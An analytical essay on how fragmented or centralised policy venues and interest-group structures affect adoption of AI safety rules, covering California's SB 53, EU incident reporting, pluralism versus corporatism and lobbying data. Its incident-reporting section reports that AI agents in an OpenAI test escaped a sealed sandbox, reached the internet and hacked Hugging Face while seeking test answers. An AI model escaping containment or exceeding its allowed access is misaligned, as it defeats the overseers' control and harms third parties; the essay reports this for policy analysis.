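# Fragmented and centralised policy venues and the adoption of AI safety rules

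## Who makes AI safety rules and what fragmentation means

AI safety rules are binding or voluntary requirements that aim to reduce serious harm from advanced AI. They apply mostly to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. No single body writes these rules. Several American states and the European Union have passed laws, Congress is still debating a national one, and the companies have written many rules for themselves. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) reported 154 AI policy initiatives of all kinds by national authorities and 166 by international organisations between 2015 and 2021. Political scientists have long asked whether spreading authority this widely helps or hinders the adoption of protective rules, and the question now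 applies to AI.

AI safety rules differ in how much they constrain developers. The lightest rules require a developer to publish how it manages risk and what its tests found, or to tell the authorities when something goes wrong. Heavier rules require it to meet a testing standard that someone else has set, or to let in outside auditors. The heaviest allow a government to block a model's release or order it shut down.

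California has considered nearly the whole range. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, is near the light end. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach, in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check the claims. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and a kill switch, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. In November 2026 the state returned to heavier options. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends mandatory independent testing, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap AI systems that design their own successors, though these proposals are not law.

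### One duty followed through its venues

A venue is a body with authority to make, block or change a rule. Venues are fragmented when several of them share authority over one subject and none commands the others. Serious incident reporting is an example, because almost every kind of venue could require it, and an incident in 2026 tested the requirements that already existed.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had broken out of a sealed test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and the agents went looking for the answers. Arnold and Llerena (2026) asked in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* whether any American law required the company to tell anyone, and answered "arguably no".

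California's law is the obvious place to look. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authority, and death or injury results;
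- a catastrophic risk comes about, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a short list of causes;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody died in the Hugging Face breach, so only the last could apply. A state official told a legislative hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this to an express exclusion for such tests. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit *deception*, and OpenAI's was designed to elicit hacking. Arnold and Llerena think the requirement of increased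 catastrophic risk is the bigger obstacle, and that seems the better reading.

Other states' laws did not help either, because New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in the same words. New York's law also does not take effect until January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley.

Congress could impose a single duty nationwide but has not. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June draft that would have displaced state laws for three years. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that by November one of the draft's two sponsors was reworking a federal bill to widen incident reporting and override only the weaker state laws. A federal agency could impose the duty by regulation, but only under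 a power it already has. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring regular reports from developers training the largest models, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the rule was final.

The European Union's AI Act does require providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, as draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025) note. A voluntary code offers companies one way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code sets the deadline by the type of harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A serious cybersecurity breach is therefore reportable even if nobody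 dies. Whether the duty covers an unreleased model in a company's own test is a separate question. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce these rules, which was some weeks after the breach.

Outside the EU, incident reporting is voluntary. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has published a common format for incident reports, and the Commission's draft guidelines are meant to match it where possible. But the OECD cannot make a company file a report, and no body above it can either. Tallberg and colleagues contrast AI with trade, where the World Trade Organization is at the centre of the system. An industry group can bind its members only as far as they consent. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers,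 arranges for its members to share information about threats with one another, which is useful but is not public reporting.

OpenAI voluntarily published an account of the breach and let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate it on terms the company set. According to Mission Local, the investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, though OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to assess how well the company had responded.

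These venues overlap but do not form a hierarchy. SB 53 lets California's emergency office accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule in place of the law's own reporting requirement, although no such federal rule exists. It also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they write for themselves, which lets the state enforce a company's own commitments.

### Many venues and many voices

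The number of bodies that can make a rule is separate from the number of organisations that speak for each interest, though people often confuse the two. Representation is fragmented when many organisations speak for an interest and none can make commitments on behalf of the others.

American AI policy is fragmented in both respects. The states and Congress all have a claim to regulate AI, and each developer mostly speaks only for itself. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the breach. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, and neither position bound Google or Meta.

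In Switzerland, the cantons, two chambers of parliament and voters in referendums can all make or stop policy, while a few national associations represent business, labour and farming. Britain is closer to the reverse. Parliament at Westminster can override any other domestic body, but many organisations represent business and the unions, and their national federations cannot bind their members. Sweden in the 1970s concentrated both policymaking and representation, with a single-chamber parliament and one large confederation each for employers and manual workers.

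The four cases are rough, and specialists would dispute some details of each, but they show that either kind of fragmentation can exist without the other. So when a safety bill fails in the United States, the failure alone doesn't show whether too many bodies had to approve it or too many lobbies made conflicting demands.

### What counts as adoption

A government adopts a safety rule when it enacts one, and a developer when it takes one on. Stopping there would treat SB 53 and a law with audits and shutdown powers as equal successes. Four measures give a fairer picture:

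- *Enactment*: whether the rule exists at all.
- *Strictness*: how much it demands, how fast, and with what penalty.
- *Coverage*: which developers, which models and which places it reaches.
- *Compliance*: whether those it covers do what it requires, and go on doing it.

American states have passed three laws on incident reporting while Congress passed none, but the state laws are not strict. All three share a definition of an incident that Arnold and Llerena consider far too narrow, and a report needs little more than a date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies. A report under the European code covers the chain of events, the harm, the company's response and, in time, an analysis of the root cause.

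An AI safety law can be strict in some ways and lenient in others. New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* records that the final version of New York's law dropped third-party audits and lowered the fines.

Which developers a law covers depends on its thresholds for computing power and revenue. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The EU presumes systemic risk from 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the European code's safety chapter assumed that it would cover 5 to 15 providers, but warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the threshold. In New York, by contrast,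 an amendment narrowed the group of developers with the heaviest duties by replacing a computing threshold with a revenue one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Compliance is the hardest of the four to observe. SB 53 carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). But the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". If almost nothing triggers a reporting duty, almost nobody can break it, so a clean record is very weak evidence of compliance. Where a duty does apply, people may disagree about what it requires. A watchdog, the Midas Project, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a model without safeguards its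 own framework called for. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

SB 1047, by contrast, was strict but never enacted. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face breach. He may be right, but he is not a neutral judge, and nobody can observe how companies would have behaved if it had become law.

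### Agreement by all and action by one

Whether more venues lead to more rules depends mainly on how the venues are connected. In some arrangements any one body can adopt a rule alone, while in others every body must agree first. Political scientists use the term "veto player" for an actor whose agreement is needed to change the law.

Fragmentation can mean that several bodies must all agree to a rule or that each can make one alone. Adding bodies makes a rule less likely in the first case and more likely in the second, assuming they decide independently. If *n* bodies must all agree and each has a probability *p* of doing so, the chance of a rule is *p*^*n*. With five bodies and a 70% chance for each, that is about 17%, and a sixth body lowers it to 12%. If each body can act alone, the chance of at least one rule is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With five bodies and only a 20% chance for each, that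 is about 67%, and a sixth raises it to 74%.

The percentages are invented, and the results depend heavily on the assumption that venues decide independently. Real venues respond to the same events, parties and lobbies. Suppose half of all years are good for safety rules, perhaps because of a frightening incident, and half are bad. In the first arrangement, each body agrees with 90% probability in a good year and 50% in a bad one. In the second, each acts with 35% probability in a good year and 5% in a bad one. The averages are still 70% and 20%, but the gap between the two arrangements' results is smaller.

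| How the five decisions relate | All must agree (70% each) | Any one can act (20% each) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17% | 67% |
| Shared good and bad years | 31% | 56% |
| Perfectly in step | 70% | 20% |

If the bodies always decide the same way, the ranking reverses. Rivalry has the opposite effect, and the chance that all the bodies agree can fall to zero if any proposal that appeals to one chamber puts off the other. Legislators also watch other venues, so one state's law may make adoption more likely in the next state, or less likely if legislators there decide the problem is already being handled.

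The probabilities also depend on the content of the bill. If sponsors soften a proposal until each of five veto players is 90% likely to accept it, the chance of enactment rises from 17% to 59%, but the bill is less strict. Something like this happened in California between SB 1047 and SB 53. California also shows that a state that can act without the agreement of other states still has veto players of its own, in this case two legislative chambers and a governor.

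The 67% is the chance that at least one venue adopts a rule, which may cover only part of the territory. If the venues act independently, the most likely way for this to happen is that exactly one adopts a rule (41%), and the chance that all five do is about 1 in 3,000. If the venues are also of equal size, on average one fifth of the territory ends up with a rule. Joint consent gives a 17% chance of a rule across the whole territory, so expected coverage is nearly the same under both arrangements.

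How much one jurisdiction's rule affects people elsewhere depends on what the rule requires. When California makes a company publish a safety framework on its website, people in Texas or France can read it too. But an incident report goes confidentially to one state office. The report is exempt from California's public records law, and the office may, but need not, share it with the federal government.

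## Many competing interest groups or a few broad ones

Whether a venue adopts a safety rule depends partly on who lobbies it. Political scientists have argued since the 1950s about whether many competing groups or a few broad associations serve the public better. Their most relevant tests concern pollution, which, like AI risk, threatens many people but would be prevented mostly at the cost of a few firms.

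### Pluralism and its critics

David Truman gave the classic account of competition between groups in *The Governmental Process* (1951). People who share an attitude organise when something disturbs their lives, such as a slump or a new technology, and make demands of government. Their success disturbs others, who organise in turn. Truman thought two things restrained every group. Most people belong to several groups with conflicting aims, so a group that makes extreme demands loses some of its members' support. Politicians also consider the interests of people who have not yet organised, because they might do so if provoked.

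In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl traced decisions on urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut, and found that mostly different people influenced each. Residents had very unequal amounts of money, expertise and social standing, but those who lacked one resource often had another. This view, that many voluntary groups compete and no single elite wins everything, became known as pluralism. A pluralist would expect an event like the Hugging Face breach to bring new groups into the argument over AI rules and change what legislators hear.

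E. E. Schattschneider replied in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that most people never join the competition. In the pluralist heaven, he wrote, "the heavenly chorus sings with a strong upper-class accent", and he guessed that about 90% of the population had no part in pressure groups. In 1962, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out a related weakness in Dahl's method. Dahl studied decisions that the city had taken, so he could not see the influence of anyone who had kept a question off the agenda.

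Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why some interests are better represented than others. If a group would gain *V* in total from a policy, one member would receive a fraction *F* of that gain, and a campaign for the policy costs *C*, the member will pay for the campaign alone only if *F* × *V* > *C*. For example, suppose an audit rule would cost each of five developers $50 million and be worth $5 to each of 200 million adults, and a campaign on either side costs $10 million. The rule is worth having, because the public would gain $1 billion and the developers would lose $250 million. But any one developer would come out ahead by funding the whole campaign against it, while no adult would spend $10 million to gain $5. An adult has little reason to contribute even $1, because the rule will pass or fail regardless.

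Large groups do sometimes organise, and Olson thought they did so mainly by offering members benefits that outsiders couldn't get, such as insurance or professional services. He also allowed for a rich member who values the outcome enough to pay for everyone. Much of the advocacy on AI risk fits this second case, because it has depended on a few large donors. Its strength is therefore a poor measure of how many people share the concern.

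### Corporatism

Other democracies organise interests quite differently. Philippe Schmitter's "Still the Century of Corporatism?" (1974) set out the contrast by defining corporatism and pluralism as opposites on the same list of features.

| Feature | Pluralism | Corporatism |
|---|---|---|
| Number of associations | No fixed number, often several for one interest | A limited number, one for each category |
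| Membership | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Relations within a category | Associations compete | One association has the field to itself |
| Internal order | No hierarchy | Local and sector bodies answer to a national one |
| Categories | Groups define their own | Categories follow economic function, such as labour or farming |
| Official standing | None | The state recognises or licenses the association |
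| State control | None over leaders or demands | Some, in exchange for the monopoly |

These are ideal types, and no country matches either column exactly. Schmitter also distinguished the corporatism that dictatorships such as Salazar's Portugal imposed from the kind that developed in democracies such as Sweden. Later writers usually call the democratic kind neo-corporatism, and they often relax the requirement of compulsory membership. The important features for safety rules are that a few associations bargain regularly with the government and can hold their members to the agreements.

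### When a broad group accepts a costly rule

Olson's first book gives no reason to expect broad groups to form, but *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), his second, explains why they would be desirable. It argues that a group's behaviour depends on how much of society it contains. An organisation whose members earn 1% of national income will gain from a special privilege unless it costs society 100 times what it brings them, because other people bear 99% of the loss. If the members earn a third of national income, they stop gaining once the social cost is three times the benefit. Olson called these broader groups "encompassing".

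The same reasoning applies to safety rules. Let *B* be the total benefit of a rule to society, *s* the share of it that goes to a group's members, and *c* the cost those members bear. The group should support the rule if

*s* × *B* > *c*.

Suppose a rule's total benefit *B* is 100, its cost *c* is 20, and the firms that pay belong to the group in each case. A group that receives 5% of the benefit gains 5, pays 20 and opposes the rule. A group that receives 40% gains 40, pays 20 and supports it. A group gains from the rule only if its share of the benefit exceeds *c*/*B*, here 20%. The rule is equally good for society in both cases, and only the breadth of the group differs.

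Applying this argument to AI requires several assumptions, some of which look doubtful. An association of every frontier developer would be very large in economic terms, but it would exclude nearly everyone a serious accident might harm. So it could represent the whole industry and still be narrow in Olson's sense. An encompassing group would have to include the businesses that use AI, and probably workers and consumers too.

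Even a group that broad may not receive much of the benefit, because a catastrophe would also harm people in other countries and people not yet born. Adding users to the group can also increase its losses from a rule, if the rule delays products they want. The following figures, invented like the earlier ones, show how easily the answer changes.

| Group | Members' benefit | Members' cost | Position |
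|---|---|---|---|
| Developers alone, with 5% of the benefit | 5 | 20 | Oppose |
| Broad association, with 40% | 40 | 20 | Support |
| The same, but half of all the benefit goes abroad | 20 | 20 | Indifferent |
| The same as the second, but delays cost AI users 15 | 40 | 35 | Barely support |
| Both complications together | 20 | 35 | Oppose |

The members also have to believe in the benefit. If they think there is only an even chance that the danger is real, the expected benefit in the second row falls to 20, equal to the cost. Such doubt matters more for AI than for smog, which people can see. The developers inside the association lose even if the members as a whole gain, so the other members have to outvote or compensate them. Whether they can depends on how the association makes decisions.

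### The evidence from pollution

Environmental politics is the closest thing to a test of this question. Scruggs (2003) noted in *Sustaining Abundance* that most writers on the subject assumed pluralism would help. Their reasoning was that new concerns can reach policymakers when no association has a monopoly on representation, rival business groups are less entrenched, and a government with few ties to industry should be readier to impose costs on it.

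The first argument for corporatism is that regular bargaining lets a government make believable promises to compensate those who lose from a rule. A factory owner who expects to bear the cost of a pollution law, for example, has less reason to fight it if he trusts that he will be compensated. Olson argues that national associations also include many of the winners along with the losers. Scruggs adds that the associations' leaders can explain a rule's benefits to members who would otherwise notice only its costs, and that environmental groups have to become better organised and more attentive to the economy to compete in such a system.

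In *Institutions and Environmental Performance in Seventeen Western Democracies*, Scruggs (1999) used multiple regression to compare the environmental progress of seventeen rich countries since the early 1970s, controlling for income and the weight of manufacturing. He found that neo-corporatist countries did much better than pluralist ones. He later repeated the analysis with data for 1980 to 1995 and further controls, and the advantage remained.

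The 1999 article also found that neither "consensual" democracy, roughly the degree to which parties share power, nor traditional political factors explained much of the variation. This is some evidence that the organisation of interests matters separately from the design of government, and perhaps more. It is not a clean test of fragmented venues, because power-sharing between parties differs from having many bodies that can each make a rule.

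*Sustaining Abundance* measures performance by changes in sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, municipal waste, fertiliser use, glass recycling and wastewater treatment. Measuring outcomes rather than laws avoids giving countries credit for strict laws that nobody obeys, but it can't show whether corporatist countries adopted stricter rules or just complied better with similar ones.

With only seventeen countries, a simple correlation has to exceed about 0.48 to pass the usual 5% significance test, so a factor must account for nearly a quarter of the variation to be detected. Scruggs therefore reran the analysis without the most influential countries, on Western Europe alone, and with each pollution measure left out in turn. These checks cannot fully separate the effect of corporatism from the effects of whatever else Sweden, Austria and Norway have in common.

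They all have generous welfare states. *Varieties of capitalism and environmental performance* (Jordán, 2025) compares twenty Western countries by the ecological footprint of what they consume. Unlike Scruggs's measures, the footprint includes pollution from making imported goods, so a country doesn't look clean just because it buys its steel from abroad. Countries that spent more on universal benefits such as health care had smaller footprints at a given level of growth, plausibly because people with a safety net feel less threatened by environmental rules. The welfare state may therefore account for some of the apparent effect of corporatism.

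Jordán had no firm expectation about corporatism itself, because earlier findings conflict. Detlef Jahn, whose index of corporatism the study uses, found that corporatism went with worse environmental performance up to the 1980s and better performance afterwards. Scruggs's first study, which covered much of the earlier period, found that it went with better performance. The two measured corporatism and performance differently, which may explain the conflict. If so, the direction of the effect depends on how it is measured, which makes it hard to rely on.

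A comparison of two similar countries gives a better idea of what might be going on. Gronow, Ylä-Anttila and colleagues (2019), in *Divergent neighbors*, examined the networks of organisations that make climate policy in Finland and Sweden. Both countries have corporatist traditions, but Sweden has the more ambitious policy and has cut emissions further. They split corporatism into its parts:

- *Inclusiveness*, or how many kinds of organisation take part, was higher in Sweden and seemed to help.
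- *Consensus-seeking*, at least among the more influential organisations, was also stronger in Sweden and also seemed to help.
- *Strong three-way bodies* of government, business and labour were more prominent in Finland. They could hold policy back when they belonged to the same coalitions and those coalitions shut out environmental groups.

Two countries are too few to establish a general rule, but the explanation accounts for the conflicting statistics. A bargain between business, labour and government protects outsiders only if someone in the negotiations represents them. In the terms of the formula, Finland's associations were large but had too small a share of the benefit.

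Edenhofer, in *Is corporatism clean or dirty?*, also argues that the effect of corporatism depends on conditions. He expects it to weaken climate policy where carbon-intensive industry has a lot of economic weight, and to strengthen it where green parties are a serious electoral threat. *Are left-wing party strength and corporatism good for the environment?* offers some support for the claim about green parties. In data on up to 21 rich countries until 1999, it found lower air pollution where green and left-libertarian parties had more seats in parliament.

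AI looks closer to the Finnish case. AI safety organisations are new, and few if any have a place in national bargaining between employers and unions. No large party was founded on the issue, as green parties were on the environment. If a government set up an AI council with the usual members, it would probably include the developers and their biggest customers but might leave out the safety groups.

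Having more advocacy groups doesn't seem to be enough for success either. Fiorino (2010) reviewed the research in *Explaining National Environmental Performance* and concluded that such groups had often been critical in particular fights, but that the link between political mobilisation and success was less clear across countries. Scruggs even found a negative association after controls, though he suspected this was because he had compared only rich countries where the public was already active.

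### Who lobbies on AI

American AI lobbying is close to the pluralist extreme. In *Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles. They found 1,332 people lobbying on these subjects in 2022 and 3,570 in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists. The number of clients rose from just over 300 to more than 1,000.

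Because one lobbyist may work for several clients, the study also counts lobbyist-client pairings, of which there were 6,110 in 2025. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of them, and non-corporate clients such as unions, universities and advocacy groups for 18%. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63, Meta with 55, the tax-software company Intuit with 51 and Amazon with 48.

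Those five together made up about 5% of the pairings, and the Chamber alone about 1.5%. Nobody could negotiate an AI rule with an organisation that has so small a share and expect the rest of business to follow. Of the 31 clients with the most lobbyists, 23 were individual companies and eight were associations. Companies also outweighed associations in federal lobbying as a whole. Between 1999 and 2018, individual firms accounted for about 45% of it and business associations for about 20%, with little change over the period.

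The study's figures are better evidence of who lobbies on AI than of what those groups want. The study counts a lobbyist if a disclosure mentions AI once, even among a dozen other subjects. A hospital association, for example, may care about insurance payments for diagnostic software and have no view on frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which safety rules would bind directly, are not among the 31 largest clients. Public Citizen campaigns for AI regulation, and a count of lobbyists can't establish the study's claim that the surge has "effectively throttled" federal rules.

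Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed responses to public consultations on the AI Act. Every type of organisation supported some form of regulation, but businesses worried less about AI's dangers than other respondents and preferred laxer rules. The gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors, which is roughly what Edenhofer's work on carbon-intensive industry would predict.

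Advocates of regulation are also divided. Lawfare's *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* describes one camp that worries mainly about catastrophe and another that worries mainly about present harms such as discrimination. It suggests that the two camps start with measures both could want, including more AI expertise in government.

Developers and investors have carried their disagreements into elections. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) mentions a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on campaigns) whose founders include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The super PAC pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. Anthropic, by contrast, announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates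 who favour AI safeguards. Although Brockman helped found the super PAC, OpenAI itself asked California for a stronger law after the Hugging Face breach. So a company's leaders don't always fund the policies that the company asks for.

The split among developers at least gives legislators who favour a rule an ally inside the industry, which they would lack if a single association spoke for every developer. How much that ally helps depends on how often lobbying decides the result.

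### Gridlock or bias

A common worry is that so many groups will block each other. The best evidence on Washington is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), for which Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues followed 98 randomly chosen issues from 1999 to 2002. Policy had not changed on about 60% of them after four years, but when it did change, it usually changed a lot.

The study offers little support for blaming this on the number of groups. Most issues had only two sides, however many organisations were active, because groups that wanted roughly the same thing ended up working together. The study puts more weight on the difficulty of moving any issue up a crowded agenda, and on the uncertainty that defenders of existing policy can raise about any change.

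Resources were also only weakly related to which side won, partly because wealthy organisations were on both sides. But existing policy already reflects who won earlier rounds, and a side that only wants to keep it unchanged usually succeeds. This favours opponents of an AI safety law in a country with no federal one, and supporters of the law in a state that has already passed one.

Virginia Gray and David Lowery studied the number of interest groups in the American states. In *The Population Ecology of Interest Representation* (1996), they treated lobbying organisations somewhat as biologists treat animals competing for food. Bigger state economies supported more organisations, but their number grew more slowly as each field became crowded and newcomers found it harder to attract members and money. In a 1988 paper, they had found little support in the states for Olson's prediction that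 economic growth would slow as interest groups accumulated. Their work is evidence against the idea that groups multiply until government stops functioning, but it provides less evidence about whether states with many groups pass weaker safety laws.

Bias is harder to dismiss than gridlock, and harder to measure. Birhane and colleagues tried to map how AI companies influence regulation. They listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and political donations to sponsoring research and hyping products, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation.

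The total is a count of reported behaviour, and the researchers say it does not measure how much capture occurs. It also depends heavily on which articles they read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that came from a researchers' discussion group, but in only 3% of the 75 that came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Two people read each article separately and at first chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100, though they settled most differences by discussion. Some mechanisms, such as hype, would count as capture only if they changed a rule for the worse, which the study did not test.

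The evidence that having many interest groups causes gridlock is weak, and the evidence for bias mostly concerns access to policymakers. Business has far more lobbyists than everyone else and uses them, but nobody has yet measured how much stricter AI rules would be if it had fewer.

### A race between learning and lobbying

Any bias may also grow with the industry. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, argues that governments don't yet know which rules AI needs, and that they learn about most harms only when people use the technology. But wider use also makes the industry bigger and gives it more political power. By the time policymakers know which rules are needed, firms may be able to block them.

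The argument depends on how well economic size converts into political power. Callander lists four things that let a group deliver votes: the number of people who depend on it, a sympathetic message, money, and supporters in the right places under the electoral rules. AI developers have plenty of money, but they employ few people for their size, and surveys suggest that much of the public is wary of them. Data centres might change where the industry has supporters, since they give it a stake in many more districts.

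The rise from 1,332 to 3,570 lobbyists in three years fits the idea of a race, but three states passed incident-reporting laws during the same period. Callander doesn't forecast dates, so neither fact proves or disproves his argument. He cites as a warning the crypto industry, which became the largest political contributor of the 2024 American election cycle while still quite new.

Early entrants may also use their power against rivals. A well-connected developer can press for standards that suit its own technical approach, which gives later companies a reason to copy that approach instead of trying another. A safety rule backed by a powerful developer may therefore be partly a barrier to competitors. The rule may still be good, but the developer's support is weaker evidence of its quality than it first appears.

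Callander would concentrate authority over AI and divide the industry. Congress could give that authority to a new agency dedicated to AI, or at least choose one existing agency early, before firms can pick the regulator they prefer. It could also keep the parts of the industry with the most money separate from those with the most jobs and public sympathy, so that no single group gains all the sources of political power.

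Dividing AI developers from one another is compatible with Olson's preference for broad groups. A united AI industry would be powerful without being encompassing, because most of the people at risk would still be outside it. A broad bargain could include the public while the developers remain divided. The arrangement to fear lies between many competing groups and a broad bargain, where the industry is united and nobody else is represented.

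Callander hopes that politically divided firms will reveal what they know about the technology as they lobby against each other. But his work with Hongyi Li suggests that firms hoping to profit from AI are reluctant to disclose its harms, and that market competition makes this information harder to extract. Rivals may willingly expose each other's weaknesses, but they have much less reason to mention a danger that all their models share.

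## How umbrella groups settle on a common position

An umbrella group speaks for many firms or organisations, which rarely all want the same thing. Before it can support or oppose an AI safety bill, it has to settle on a single position. That position depends on what the members want, but also on the group's voting rules, the dues members pay and the judgement of its staff. Two associations with the same members could therefore take opposite sides on the same bill.

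### Keeping members and keeping access

Schmitter and Streeck, in *The organization of business interests*, describe two pressures on a business association. It has to give firms enough reason to join and keep paying, which they call the logic of membership. It also has to give officials enough reason to deal with it, which they call the logic of influence.

An association's members and the officials it deals with often want conflicting things from it. Members want it to repeat their views as forcefully as possible, while officials prefer a workable compromise that the association can persuade its members to accept. An association loses members if it compromises too readily, but it is of little use to a government trying to write a rule if it never does.

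The services an association offers can ease the conflict. A small firm that joined for training or legal advice may hardly notice what the association says about AI. The association's leaders then have more freedom to bargain, but they also speak for that firm without knowing much about its views.

Hanegraaff, Pritoni and colleagues (2026), in *The Logic of Brokerage*, surveyed about 2,000 groups in seven European countries to see how they respond to these pressures. Over 40% spent time building relationships with organisations whose interests conflicted with their own. Groups that wanted a regular place in policymaking across many subjects did this more, as the logic of influence would predict. The study found no direct evidence that groups more focused on their members avoided it. Citizen groups did it less than others, which may matter for AI safety organisations that hope to bargain with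 developers.

### An example with five firms

Suppose an association has five member firms, and their ideal levels of strictness for a new audit rule are 1, 4, 6, 7 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. There is no rule now, which counts as 0. Each firm prefers whichever option is closer to its ideal.

If all five firms must agree, the association can support a rule of at most 2, even though four of them want a rule of at least 4. The first firm likes a rule of 2 as much as no rule, because both are one step from its ideal, and it would block anything stricter.

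If a majority decides, the position is 6, because the firms at 6, 7 and 8 would choose it over anything weaker and the firms at 1, 4 and 6 would choose it over anything stricter. If votes are proportional to dues and the firm at 1 pays more than half of the dues, the position is 1.

The result under unanimity is a lowest common denominator, meaning that the least willing member sets the limit. Small changes to the example produce very different results.

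| How the association decides | Strictness it can support |
|---|---|
| All five must agree | At most 2 |
| Majority vote | 6 |
| Votes by dues, and the first firm pays over half | 1 |
| Majority vote, but only the firms at 1, 4 and 8 take part | 4 |
| All must agree, after the first firm has left | At most 8 |
| All five must agree, and legislators will otherwise pass a rule of 10 | At least 6 |

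The last row is the most relevant to AI. When the alternative is a rule of 10, the firm at 8 will accept anything from 6 upwards, and so will the other four. The members and the voting rule are the same as in the first row, yet the association can now support a much stricter rule. A weak position may therefore mean that an industry doesn't fear strict legislation, rather than that its members couldn't accept a stricter rule.

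Majority voting doesn't fully remove the first firm's power either. A rule of 6 leaves it worse off than no rule, so it may threaten to quit. If the firm pays a large part of the budget, the others may give way, and an association that formally uses majority voting will then behave as if it needed unanimity.

Requiring unanimity can also leave the association with no position, rather than a weak one. If the current rule is at 5, the firms at 1 and 4 want to relax it and the other three want to tighten it. No change has everyone's support, so the association says nothing and its members lobby for themselves.

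It is reasonable to expect an umbrella group to settle on the lowest common denominator when every member can block a position, no rule exists yet, and nobody expects a strict one, but not when a majority can decide and reluctant members have no better alternative to staying in the group.

### Voting, dues and staff

Egerod, Libgober and Thieme (2026), in the draft paper *Who Governs the Business Association?*, provide the best evidence on which of these cases is common in the United States. They asked the tax authorities for the governing documents of 328 groups chosen at random from a list of 2,532 American trade and business associations. They received 112, nearly all of which contained explicit voting rules.

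About three-quarters of these associations gave every member in the main class an equal vote. Around 10% weighted votes by resources or payments, and about 6% gave no vote to members outside the board. These percentages are rough because the missing documents were not a random sample. The votes also mostly concern who sits on the board, and an elected board may still seek consensus before committing the association to anything.

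Dues are much less equal. Among about 1,000 associations with data, 87% charged members different amounts, and in the median association the highest dues were nearly four times the lowest. But the largest payer typically paid only about a third more than the second largest. So it is probably rare for one firm to pay more than half of an association's budget. A more realistic worry is that several large firms together pay for much of it.

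Large firms also get more of the board seats. Listed companies with a seat had roughly eight times the assets of others in their industry and were 25 percentage points more likely to lobby on their own.

Egerod and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design to test whether board seats matter. They compared how an association's behaviour changed after a firm that lobbies joined its board with the change in associations that no such firm had joined. The arrival of a large firm made an association more likely to lobby, especially where the same companies stayed on the board for years. Unequal dues made no clear difference in the main analysis, although a second way of matching the records suggested that large firms had more influence where dues were more unequal.

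The result concerns only whether an association lobbied at all. A powerful new board member might lead it to lobby more without changing what it asks for. So the study supports the idea that large firms can direct an association's effort, but it can't show whether they shift its positions towards weaker rules.

Staff often outlast the members who are supposed to supervise them. Only 28% of associations kept half of their board across any five-year gap, while 62% kept the same chief executive across at least one. Long tenure may give an executive more influence than most members have, or it may just mean that the members are content.

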